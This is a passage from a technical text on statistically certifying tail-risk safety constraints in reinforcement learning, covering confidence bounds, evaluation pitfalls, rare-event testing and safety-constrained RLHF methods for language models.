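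### Counting violations

A basic test has four steps.

1. Choose the budget, ε, the confidence level and the number of episodes n before seeing any results.
2. Freeze the policy, including the way it picks its actions.
3. Run it on n new, independent episodes and add up the undiscounted cost of each.
4. Count the violations, k, and calculate an upper bound on the violation probability. The policy passes if the bound is at most ε.

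The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of episodes. For k below n, it is the value of p that solves

∑ (n choose j) · pʲ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations if the true violation probability is p. The solution for p is the (1−δ)-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, which a spreadsheet can compute.

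With no violations, the sum has a single term, (1−p)ⁿ. A policy with a violation probability above ε produces n clean episodes with probability below (1−ε)ⁿ, so the test needs (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε).

For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, n must be at least 2.996/0.1054 = 28.4, so the smallest whole number of episodes is 29. For the same δ and small ε, n is roughly 3/ε.

| ε | Episodes needed with no violations | Episodes needed with one violation |
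|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 236 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

With 100 episodes and ε = 0.1, the policy can have at most four violations to pass. If its true violation probability were exactly 10%, four or fewer violations would occur in 2.4% of tests and five or fewer in 5.8%. The second figure exceeds the permitted 5%, so five violations in 100 episodes are too many to certify a limit of 10%.

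This is a problem for quantile-constrained training, which tends to produce policies that violate the constraint about as often as the limit allows. A policy with a violation probability of exactly 10% passes the 100-episode test only 2.4% of the time. A policy at 5% passes 44% of the time, and one at 2% passes 95% of the time. The designer should therefore train for a smaller ε than the one to be certified, or run a much longer test. For a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes are enough if there are no violations, but 2,275 are needed if there are 100, an observed rate of 4.4%.

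An episode also counts as a failure if the robot does not complete the task, so that a policy can't pass by doing nothing. This rule changed the result for a TRPO-Lagrangian policy on a car-driving task. The policy exceeded the budget in 3.0% of episodes, which alone would have met the 5% limit. With unfinished tasks included, the failure rate was 4.6% and its upper bound was 5.1%, so the policy failed.

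### Bounds on the quantile and CVaR

The same counting argument gives an upper bound on the quantile. For 100 episodes, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is the fifth-highest cost. The true quantile can exceed this bound only if at most four episodes have costs at or above the quantile, which has a probability of at most 2.4%. Checking that the fifth-highest cost is within budget is the same test as allowing at most four violations. For ε = 0.02, 100 episodes are too few for even the highest cost to be a valid bound.

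Vincent and colleagues' bound holds for a cost distribution of any shape, even one with no maximum cost. It mainly requires that the episodes are independent and that the simulator reproduces the conditions of use.

CVaR is much harder to certify. An estimate for ε = 0.1 from 100 episodes uses only the ten highest costs. The test may also miss rare events. If 1% of episodes cost 1,000, they alone raise CVaR to at least 100, but 37% of 100-episode tests will contain none of them.

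Any distribution-free upper bound on CVaR therefore needs a known limit on the cost of a single episode. Without one, an event too rare to appear in the test could have a cost high enough to make the bound false. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, put an existing bound into a readable form. Let b be the highest possible cost and

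g = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If g is below ε, then with confidence 1−δ

CVaR ≤ (1 − g/ε) · A + (g/ε) · b,

where A is the average cost of the worst ε − g share of the test episodes. If g is at least ε, the bound is simply b. For 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, g is 0.122, so at ε = 0.1 the bound is the maximum cost whatever the test finds. It takes at least 150 episodes for the data to have any influence.

Suppose b is 1,000 and every test episode has zero cost. Using the formula, the evaluator then needs about 240,000 episodes to certify a CVaR of at most 25. With a more direct argument, about 1,200 are enough. After n episodes with zero cost, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most a share p ≈ 3/n of episodes have a nonzero cost. No episode's cost exceeds 1,000, so CVaR is at most 1,000 · p/ε. Certifying the quantile limit takes 29 episodes. Tetteh and Fleming measured a CVaR of 0 for their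 OQ-SAC policies on HalfCheetah, with 100 test episodes for each policy. By the same bound on CVaR, the true CVaR of any one of these policies could still be nearly 300.

Limits on the mean have the same weakness, because a rare, very high cost can move the mean. GS and colleagues measured a mean cost of 29.3 over 10,000 episodes for a TRPO-Lagrangian policy on PointGoal1, and used Hoeffding's inequality to get an upper bound of 44.3. The inequality uses only the range of possible costs, here 1,000. A bound that also uses the measured variance would be tighter. For a standard deviation of 50, it would add about 3 to the mean instead of 15. Even so, a violation probability is easier to certify than a mean or a CVaR, which is a practical advantage of quantile constraints.

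### Testing the wrong policy

Averaging over training runs can hide a run that failed. Tetteh and Fleming trained five OQ-SAC policies on Walker2d. The policies' average CVaR was 10.7, but one had a CVaR of 28.3, above the budget of 25. Averaging violation rates can hide a failure in the same way. If four policies never exceed the budget and a fifth exceeds it in 40% of episodes, the average violation rate is 8%.

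A certificate applies to one frozen policy, and retraining with the same settings produces a different policy. To certify the training method, the evaluator has to sample training runs as well as episodes. If all five runs in a sample produce safe policies, up to 45% of future runs could still produce unsafe ones, at 95% confidence.

Another error is to test many checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) and report the best. If 20 checkpoints all have a violation probability of 10% and each gets its own 29-episode test, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. The simplest remedy is to pick a checkpoint using one set of episodes and test it on another. The evaluator can instead divide δ by the number of checkpoints, which raises the requirement to 57 episodes without a violation for each checkpoint. Fixed random seeds cause a similar problem because the episodes they generate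 no longer count as new once a developer has tuned a policy on them.

An evaluator may also keep extending a test until the policy passes. Suppose the evaluator stops after seeing no violations in 29 episodes, at most one in 46, or at most two in 61. Each would be a valid pass if the evaluator had chosen that number of episodes in advance. But with three chances, a policy with a violation probability of 10% passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%. *AnyRank* (2026) identifies such stopping rules as a source of false positives and uses sequential tests, which account for checking the data repeatedly.

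GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This is safe if the evaluator fixes the final number of episodes in advance and stops early only to reject a policy. If every extension gives the policy another chance to pass, the Clopper–Pearson bound no longer holds at its stated confidence level.

The tested policy must also choose its actions the same way as the deployed one. Many trained policies sample their actions at random, but evaluators often test a deterministic version that always takes the mean or most likely action. In the two-route example, a policy that takes the risky route with probability 0.1 has no violations if the test uses only its most likely action, but it exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes when it samples its actions.

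Testing a random policy doesn't establish that its deterministic version is safe to deploy. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that the deterministic version can violate a constraint on the final state by more than the random version does on average. The possible difference grows with the randomness of the actions and the curvature of their effect on the final state. In the experiments of *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), random policies were safer than deterministic ones. The paper suggests that this is because a deterministic policy always takes an action it wrongly treats as safe, while a random policy sometimes takes a different one.

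### Testing the wrong cost or conditions

A test based on discounted costs can miss long violations late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is unsafe throughout the last 500 steps of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of only 0.65. Tangri and Calliess define the violation probability in terms of discounted cost, although their experiments use a discount factor of 1. With a factor of 0.99, a policy could meet their limit and still exceed an undiscounted budget of 25 in every episode.

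The test budget also has to be the one the operator cares about. GS and colleagues trained their Lagrangian policies with a mean limit of 25 but set the test budget at 100. They also tested the Point robot policy with other budgets, under small disturbances that hardly affected it. Averaged over the disturbance settings, the upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3% for a budget of 100, 20% for 50 and 47.5% for 25. These figures count unfinished tasks as failures, but those were under 1% of this policy's episodes. The policy therefore met a 5% limit with a budget of four times its training limit, but not with the two smaller budgets.

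Larger disturbances had a much greater effect. The table shows results for the same policy, with a budget of 100, under random noise in its sensor readings or actions. The noise level is relative to the range of each reading or action.

| Noise | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Goal not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Actions, Gaussian, 10% | 29.0 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Sensors, uniform, 5% | 26.1 | 8.2% | 18.2% |
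| Sensors, Gaussian, 5% | 31.8 | 11.2% | 31.0% |
| Sensors, Gaussian, 10% | 39.7 | 15.2% | 62.0% |

Uniform sensor noise lowered the mean cost but almost quadrupled the violation rate. An evaluator who looked only at the mean would have concluded that the noise made the robot safer. A confidence bound from 10,000 noise-free episodes would not have revealed the problem, because it applies only to the robot without noise. Vincent and colleagues show how to widen their bounds for a specified difference between simulator and reality, but this requires an estimate of that difference.

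Episodes may also depend on one another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose an evaluator runs ten layouts ten times each and finds no violations. If each layout is either always safe or always unsafe, the test contains ten independent results, not 100, so the upper bound on the violation probability is 26% instead of 3%.

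### Very rare violations

For ε = 10⁻⁶, a test needs about three million episodes without a violation. If each episode lasts ten seconds, as for the humanoid robot described earlier, the test takes almost a year of running one robot continuously. A simulator may be fast enough, but violations that depend on something missing from the simulator will never appear in the test.

However long a test is, it can't distinguish a small enough violation probability from zero. After n episodes without a violation, the true probability per episode could easily be 1/(10n), since a policy with that probability would get through n episodes without a violation about 90% of the time. To learn more, an evaluator needs either more episodes or some knowledge of what causes violations.

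*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for it. Suppose a guard stands on a robot's route in one episode out of 10,000. The evaluator draws half of the test episodes from normal conditions and places a guard on the route in the other half. The evaluator then weights each violation by the probability of its conditions in normal use divided by their probability in the test. The weight is about 0.0002 with a guard and 2 without. If 400 of 1,000 test episodes are violations, all with a guard, the estimated violation probability is 400 · 0.0002/1,000, or 0.008%. At that rate, ordinary testing would take 12,500 episodes on average to produce one violation.

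Weighted results are no longer zeros and ones, so the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement:

P(C > d) ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W · ln(2/δ)/(3(N−1)).

Here Z and V are the mean and variance of the weighted results, N is the number of test episodes, and W is the largest possible weight. Mixing in episodes from normal conditions keeps W small.

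In the guard example, the bound is 1.7%, about 200 times the estimate. The 500 or so ordinary episodes can't rule out violations unrelated to the guard, and each would count double. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes with no violations would give a bound of 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the last term of the formula is at least 8.6/N, whereas an ordinary test with no violations gives a bound of about 3/N. The method is therefore most useful when an ordinary test would contain some violations and random variation in their number is the main source of error.

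The two experiments by Dietrich and colleagues are of this type. In one, a car brakes behind another, and about 0.85% of starting conditions lead to a collision. A model of the dangerous region guided the sampling, and the bound approached the true probability much faster than an ordinary binomial bound did. The other used a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 1.37%. A million guided samples gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. The gain was small partly because the model missed some of the failures. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns that importance sampling can fail when the test distribution does not cover the failure region well. Finding that region is harder when many quantities vary at once. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*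 (2025) addresses this problem, with tests on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

Knowing what causes violations can reduce the number of test episodes far more. If the evaluator knows that violations happen only when a guard is present, 29 clean episodes with a guard are enough to bound the violation probability in such episodes at 10%. Guards appear in one episode out of 10,000, so the overall probability is at most 10⁻⁵. Ordinary testing would need about 300,000 clean episodes to establish the same bound. The bound is invalid if violations can also happen without a guard.

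*Adaptive stress testing* uses a second learning program to search for violations. This program controls disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movement of other vehicles, and earns a reward for causing a violation, with a larger reward if the disturbances are likely. The search can uncover a failure that millions of random episodes would miss, and an engineer can replay it to find the cause. The method does not give a violation probability, and a search that finds nothing does not prove the policy safe. Dietrich and colleagues note that search methods of this type usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. An evaluator can still use the failures they find to decide where to concentrate importance sampling.

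## Deciding what to do when the tail cannot be brought within budget

On some tasks, retraining a failed policy under a tighter constraint ruins its performance long before it makes the policy safe. After their audit found unsafe tails in every navigation policy, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They ran 38 training runs with a budget of 25 and one seed per configuration.

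| Family | How it works | PointGoal1 runs | PointButton1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead, and the policy puts avoiding it before reward | 13 | 0 |
| Remaining budget as state | The policy observes the unspent budget, and a penalty replaces the reward once it is gone, as in Sauté RL | 4 | 0 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | λ responds to the tail cost of the last ten training episodes | 8 | 4 |
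| Quantile critic | A critic with 32 quantiles predicts the tail cost of each action, which the policy pays for | 4 | 5 |

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but CVaR for ε = 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, CVaR was between 200 and 420, and there was almost no return at any setting. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with λ near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget.

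The evidence is limited because only 17 policies from the 38 runs went through the standard test of 100 episodes. All 17 were from PointGoal1, and one was unconstrained. The other runs have only training logs, some of which lack the episode costs needed to calculate CVaR.

PointGoal1 has at least one tail-safe policy despite this failure. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that the robot starts each episode clear of obstacles, so it can stay safe by not moving. Training did not find even this trivial solution, since the collapsed policies earned about as much reward as a stationary robot but had a far worse tail.

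### Why a tail-driven multiplier can run away

The multiplier's update suggests one reason for the collapse. A tail-driven λ changes in proportion to CVaR − d, which can be rewritten as

CVaR − d = E[C] − (d − (CVaR − E[C])).

The right-hand side is the ordinary update for the mean, with the target lowered by the gap between CVaR and the mean. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the mean was 48 and CVaR was 116, a gap of 68. The effective target for the mean is 25 − 68 = −43, which no policy can meet, so λ keeps rising until the gap shrinks. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) shows more generally that an update driven by CVaR never raises λ by less than one driven by the mean.

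A robot that has not yet learned any safe way to do the task then gets almost no credit for reward. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) describes this effect for constraints on the order and timing of events. When exploration did not satisfy the constraint, the multiplier grew until reward no longer affected the policy update. An agent pre-trained for 300,000 steps, long enough to experience satisfying the constraint, reached the threshold much faster. Pre-training might also help in navigation, but the four-family study did not try it.

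### Tail control on the velocity tasks

Tetteh and Fleming had much better results with OQ-SAC on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks. OQ-SAC has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic has 16 quantiles. The policy is penalised by λ times the average of the four highest quantiles. During data collection, OQ-SAC also shifts each action slightly towards actions that score better under an optimistic reading of the critics. λ is fixed throughout training, at 20 to 30 on the velocity tasks and 0.06 to 0.15 on the navigation tasks.

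OQ-SAC kept CVaR within 25 on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d. It did not do so on any of the four navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming removed parts of OQ-SAC one at a time to find out which mattered. The first variant averages all 16 quantiles, which turns the tail penalty into a penalty on the mean, and the second leaves out the shift in actions.

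| Variant | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: CVaR | Hopper: return | Hopper: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Mean penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| No action shift | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

Every variant was tail-safe on all three seeds. The full version trained for half as long as the others on HalfCheetah, so the returns there are not comparable. On Hopper, returns varied too much across seeds to say that the simpler versions achieve higher returns, but nothing suggests that the tail penalty helped.

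A mean penalty was enough to keep the tails safe on the four velocity tasks because the policies had almost no violations. OQ-SAC's mean cost, averaged over seeds, was between 0 and 2.4 on these tasks, below the limit of 2.5 that the εd rule gives here.

The fixed multiplier λ may have mattered more than the choice between mean and tail, but all the variants in the table share it, so the comparison can't separate its effect. A fixed λ does not fall when the mean is under budget, so training does not push the policy to use the rest of the budget. Ray and colleagues considered this kind of fixed penalty too hard to set in advance. That was a mild problem on HalfCheetah, where several of the seven multipliers that Tetteh and Fleming tried gave a safe tail with a return near 2,900.

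Training with a mean target of 10 or 5 instead of 25 also produced tail-safe policies in three of the four combinations of algorithm and task described earlier. Each result comes from one seed, and the researchers picked the best target after seeing the test results, so results on a new test could be worse. A tail objective was not sufficient either. Their version of WCSAC, with a Gaussian tail and λ fixed at 5, had a CVaR of 180 on Hopper, and on Ant it was safe but had a return of −683.

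These results justify trying a mean constraint first, at least where chance plays a small part. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) treats the Safety-Gymnasium locomotion tasks as deterministic, meaning that identical actions have identical outcomes, and adds random noise to the actions to create some risk. Without that noise, a body can run just below the speed limit in nearly every episode. But in the maze with a hidden guard, the risky route has the lower mean cost, so a designer needs a limit on the tail.

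### Are safe episodes also productive?

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when safe, high-return episodes are frequent. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, and the median return of these safe episodes was above 2,900 on both. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

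Explaining successful tail control by the frequency of safe episodes is partly circular, because if CVaR for ε = 0.1 is within budget, at least 90% of episodes must be too. Safe episodes are more useful for predicting whether further training will help a policy that does not yet meet the constraint. If the policy already does the task safely in most layouts, training can build on that behavior. If it is safe only when it barely moves, a higher penalty will probably produce more episodes in which it barely moves.

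Task type is also confounded with cost structure, because every task with a controlled tail was a velocity task and every failure was in navigation. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) provides a partial check, using five seeds, 20 million training steps and a cost limit of zero. Its algorithm requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction, and seeks to improve reward within that requirement. All its episodes were free of violations on Hopper, a velocity task, with a return of 860, but only 68% were on PointGoal2, a navigation task, with a return of 2.4. Five of the ten other algorithms tested on PointGoal2 kept more than 80% of episodes free of violations, but none of those five had a positive return.

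The exception is a navigation task in which a car drives in circles and has to stay inside a boundary. There, 99% of episodes had no violation and the return was 7.5. The highest-scoring algorithm had a return of 13, with a mean cost of 18. So difficulty does not depend only on whether a task involves navigation or locomotion. The other navigation tasks may be hard because their obstacles are scattered in a new arrangement each time.

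A quantile criterion could also change the verdict. A CVaR of 130 can occur when only about 1.1% of episodes exceed the budget, if each of those costs 1,000 and the rest of the worst tenth cost 25. Tetteh and Fleming do not give violation rates for the four-family runs, so some of them may have met a quantile constraint with ε = 0.1. Meeting it would be of little use when the return is near zero. The choice of criterion matters more for policies that work, such as the earlier one with a single hazard on the floor, which kept 90% of its episodes within budget and failed only on CVaR.

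### Five options, in order

**A lower mean target** is the first option to try because the designer changes only one number. With d = 25 and ε = 0.1, reasonable targets to try are 10, 5 and 2.5. The designer can train several seeds at each target, then test the chosen policy on new episodes. A target of zero is riskier because, as Wagner and colleagues note, λ can then only rise, which makes the outcome very sensitive to λ's starting value.

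The designer should stop tightening the safety settings once the policy earns no more reward than a stationary robot. Beyond some point, stricter settings can increase violations. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested a planner that searches for action sequences in a learned model and keeps a set distance from obstacles. On PointGoal1, widening this margin from 0 to 0.5 m cut the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%. On PointGoal2, which is more crowded, the share fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m. At 0.5 m, the planner found no permitted plan nearby in 26% of its steps and had to act anyway. Each figure comes from 30 episodes.

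The next option is to **change the task or improve the sensing**, because this addresses why safe behaviour earns so little reward. An operator might widen the aisles, lower the robot's top speed or allow more time. The test result then applies only to the changed conditions, so someone has to maintain them during deployment.

The main evidence for sensing and prediction comes from SafeDreamer, which learns a model that predicts observations, rewards and costs, then uses it to plan or to train its policy. Huang and colleagues tested it with front and rear camera views and a cost limit of 2. SafeDreamer reached a mean cost near zero on five navigation tasks, and on PointGoal1 and PointPush1 it matched the return of an unconstrained algorithm. When they removed the part of training that makes the model reconstruct what the robot observes, the cost on PointGoal1 did not fall.

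This is the best evidence that the navigation tasks themselves permit a safe tail with a useful return. A true mean of 2 would keep CVaR at or below 20. But the researchers report only averages over ten test episodes per policy. A bad layout that occurs once in 20 episodes would be missing from about 60% of such tests. They also changed what the robot observes, so their results are not directly comparable with Tetteh and Fleming's.

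**A larger ε, stated openly,** suits an operator who can accept more frequent violations. If 15 of 100 new test episodes exceed the budget, the operator should publish a violation rate of about 22%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. The operator should also publish the size of the overruns, because *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines risk by both the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences.

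A designer who relaxes the promised safety level can still keep the strict training target and publish the violation rate that the policy actually achieves. When Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit from 0 to 15 for the existing algorithms, the policies on the easier tasks became much less safe without earning substantially more reward.

**A fallback controller** takes over when the learned policy is about to do something dangerous. This requires more work than changing ε, because a second controller has to be built and tested, but it can reduce the harm itself. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps to set a limit for each action, and tightens that limit in heavy traffic. If the policy's action would exceed the limit, a safer action replaces it.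 In four simulated driving tasks, this cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7% without retraining.

The guarantee behind this method assumes that every state has an acceptable action, so it fails where it is most needed, such as when obstacles already surround the robot. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) distinguishes a fallback policy, which a program has checked only over a limited future period, from a backup policy, which is guaranteed to return the system to a set of states where it can remain safe. Stopping may qualify as a backup policy for a slow robot on an empty floor, but it is unlikely to for a car on a motorway.

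Even a purpose-built recovery controller can fail. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reduced falls during training by a factor of 43 on Ant, yet 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. That rate is per intervention, whereas ε applies to whole episodes. With three independent interventions in an episode, the chance of at least one fall would be 1 − 0.913³, or 24%. The evaluator should therefore test the policy and its fallback together.

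The fallback's trigger also needs testing. In Younger's experiments with a margin of at least 0.1 m, 93 to 98% of violations followed a plan that the model had already rated unsafe, but only about 3% of the steps with such a plan led to a violation within the planning horizon. A fallback triggered by an unsafe rating would therefore catch most violations but also intervene unnecessarily many times. Younger proposes a related trigger, activating the fallback when the planner cannot find a permitted plan, but has not tested it.

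The order of these last two options depends on the operator's duties. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to start with safer design, then add controls for the risks that remain, then inform those who use the system. A provider under this rule should consider a fallback before announcing a larger ε.

**No deployment** is the remaining choice if the complete system's risk is still more than the operator can accept. The same article requires someone to judge the residual risk acceptable, and being the best of 38 attempts does not make a policy's risk acceptable. The operator should write down the largest acceptable ε before the first training run, because after months of work it is tempting to raise the limit to whatever the best policy achieved.

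## Setting safety constraints for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and one response to one prompt is an episode. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the *reference model*, which is the language model as it was before this training.

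The reward model scores only complete responses, and some algorithms treat the whole response as a single action. With no step costs to add up, the mean loses the mathematical advantage that made it standard in robot tasks, but researchers still adopted it for language models.

### Safe RLHF and the limit on mean cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model's score C should be above 0 for a harmful response and below 0 for a harmless one.

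Dai and colleagues state the goal as C ≤ 0 for every response. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they replace this goal with a limit on the mean of C over prompts and responses, and train with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. From the second round on, the training prompts included some from *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke harmful answers.

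As in the robot tasks, the mean limit itself does not secure a low violation rate. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary questions whose answers cost −10 each. The other 5% are dangerous requests, and the model answers all of them harmfully, at a cost of 20 each. The mean is

0.95 · (−10) + 0.05 · 20 = −8.5,

which is well within a limit of 0. The limit would hold until dangerous requests made up a third of all prompts. Training can also lower the mean by making answers to cooking questions score as even more harmless.

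The robot's costs were never negative, so Markov's inequality could turn a low mean into a limit on violations. Here it needs a lower bound on the scores. If no response can score below −20, adding 20 to every score makes them all nonnegative, and the inequality becomes

P(C > 0) ≤ (E[C] + 20)/20.

To guarantee that at most 1% of responses are harmful, the mean would have to be −19.8 or lower, almost the lowest possible score.

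### Penalising each harmful response

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their algorithm, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0), so a harmless response counts as 0 and can't offset a harmful one. In each batch, responses with C ≤ 0 affect the policy only through their reward, while the others also incur a penalty of λ times their cost. The weight λ never falls but has an upper limit.

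The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. The cost model and GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the gap between the last two columns does not reflect disagreement between them alone.

| Original model | Training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
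| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

With Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, safe responses offset harmful ones in the mean cost. The mean was far below 0, but the cost model classified 23% of responses as harmful. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO had similar mean costs, but RePO had fewer than half as many violations.

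RePO's stated constraint is that no response may have a cost C above 0, but its policies violate this in 4 to 9% of cases. A low average of max(C, 0) doesn't limit the share of harmful responses, because many of them could have costs barely above 0. By Markov's inequality, it does limit the share with costs above any x > 0 to E[max(C, 0)]/x.

### HC-RLHF: a confidence test for the mean

Safe RLHF also gives no assurance that the trained model's true mean is within the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the model has to satisfy

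m + K · s ≤ d,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs. The margin K is

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n,

where B is the number of responses per update and n is the number of test prompts. For 90% confidence, t and t′ are both about 1.3. With B = 128 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.5, so if s is 10 and d is 0, the mean has to be −5 or lower. This deliberate pessimism allows for the fact that training checks the same data many times and so tends to underestimate the cost.

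The finished model then answers the test prompts. The algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the mean, m + t′ · s/√n, and returns the model only if this bound is at most d. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. With the same s and n, the bound is only 0.2 above the measured mean.

The probability that the algorithm returns a model whose mean cost exceeds d is guaranteed to be at most δ, here 10%. This guarantee covers only the mean cost, so it does not bound the share of harmful responses. The model in the earlier example that answers every dangerous request would pass easily. With a standard deviation of 6.5, its upper bound on 4,000 prompts would be about −8.4.

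The training constraint looks like the one Canary derives from Cantelli's inequality, m + s · √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d, but K is far too small to usefully bound the share of responses that exceed the limit d. A K of 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.8, which would guarantee only that at most 80% of responses exceed it. K also shrinks as the sample size grows, because it accounts for estimation error, not the spread of the costs.

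A designer could keep the two-stage procedure but use it to test the probability of a violation, which needs no additional data. The designer would count the test responses with C > 0 and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. If no more than 31 of the 4,000 test responses were violations, the test would certify at 90% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1%.

#### Results on three models

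Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. Their cost model classified 97 to 99% of the responses as safe. GPT-4o-mini compared HC-RLHF's answers to 100 prompts with those from Safe RLHF. For Llama3.2-3B, it judged HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, and for Qwen2.5-3B the numbers were 49 and 33. It also favored HC-RLHF on helpfulness for both models. Some of the advantage may come from HC-RLHF's different policy gradient method or from the lower mean cost that its margin requires.

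To check the guarantee, they repeated the procedure 30 times with the smallest model and 1,000 prompts. Every candidate passed the test, and none had a true mean above 0. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to support a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence, but the trials used resampled data and so may not have been independent. In one separate trial on Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF met mean limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

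### RAD: comparing the whole distribution with a reference

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, move from the mean to the whole distribution. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on *first-order stochastic dominance*. Applied to costs, the condition is that the new policy is at least as likely as the reference model to stay at or below every cost level x:

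P(C ≤ x) ≥ P(C_ref ≤ x) for all x.

This bounds every quantile of the new policy's cost by the reference model's. The new policy's cost is at or below the reference model's u-quantile with probability at least u, so its own u-quantile can't be higher. For any budget, the new policy is also no more likely than the reference model to exceed it.

However, the bound is relative, so the policy's cost distribution can have as heavy a tail as the reference model's. In RAD's experiments, the cost model classified 45% of the reference model's responses as harmful, and dominance alone would allow the same share after training. A designer who needs an absolute limit has to start from a reference model that already meets it or add a separate constraint.

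RAD also asks for something weaker than dominance. Writing q(u) and q_ref(u) for the two quantile functions, it requires

∫ max(q_ref(u) − q(u), 0) du ≥ κ, with u from 0 to 1.

This constraint adds up the improvements and ignores the quantiles that got worse. Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses cost −5 and the rest cost 10, and training changes these costs to −20 and 40. The improvements add up to 0.9 · 15 = 13.5, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. Improvements in most responses can therefore still compensate for much higher costs in the worst tenth. Chittepu and colleagues state that the full guarantee requires these cost increases, or reverse violations, to vanish, and that they typically approach zero as training converges.

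#### Quantile weights

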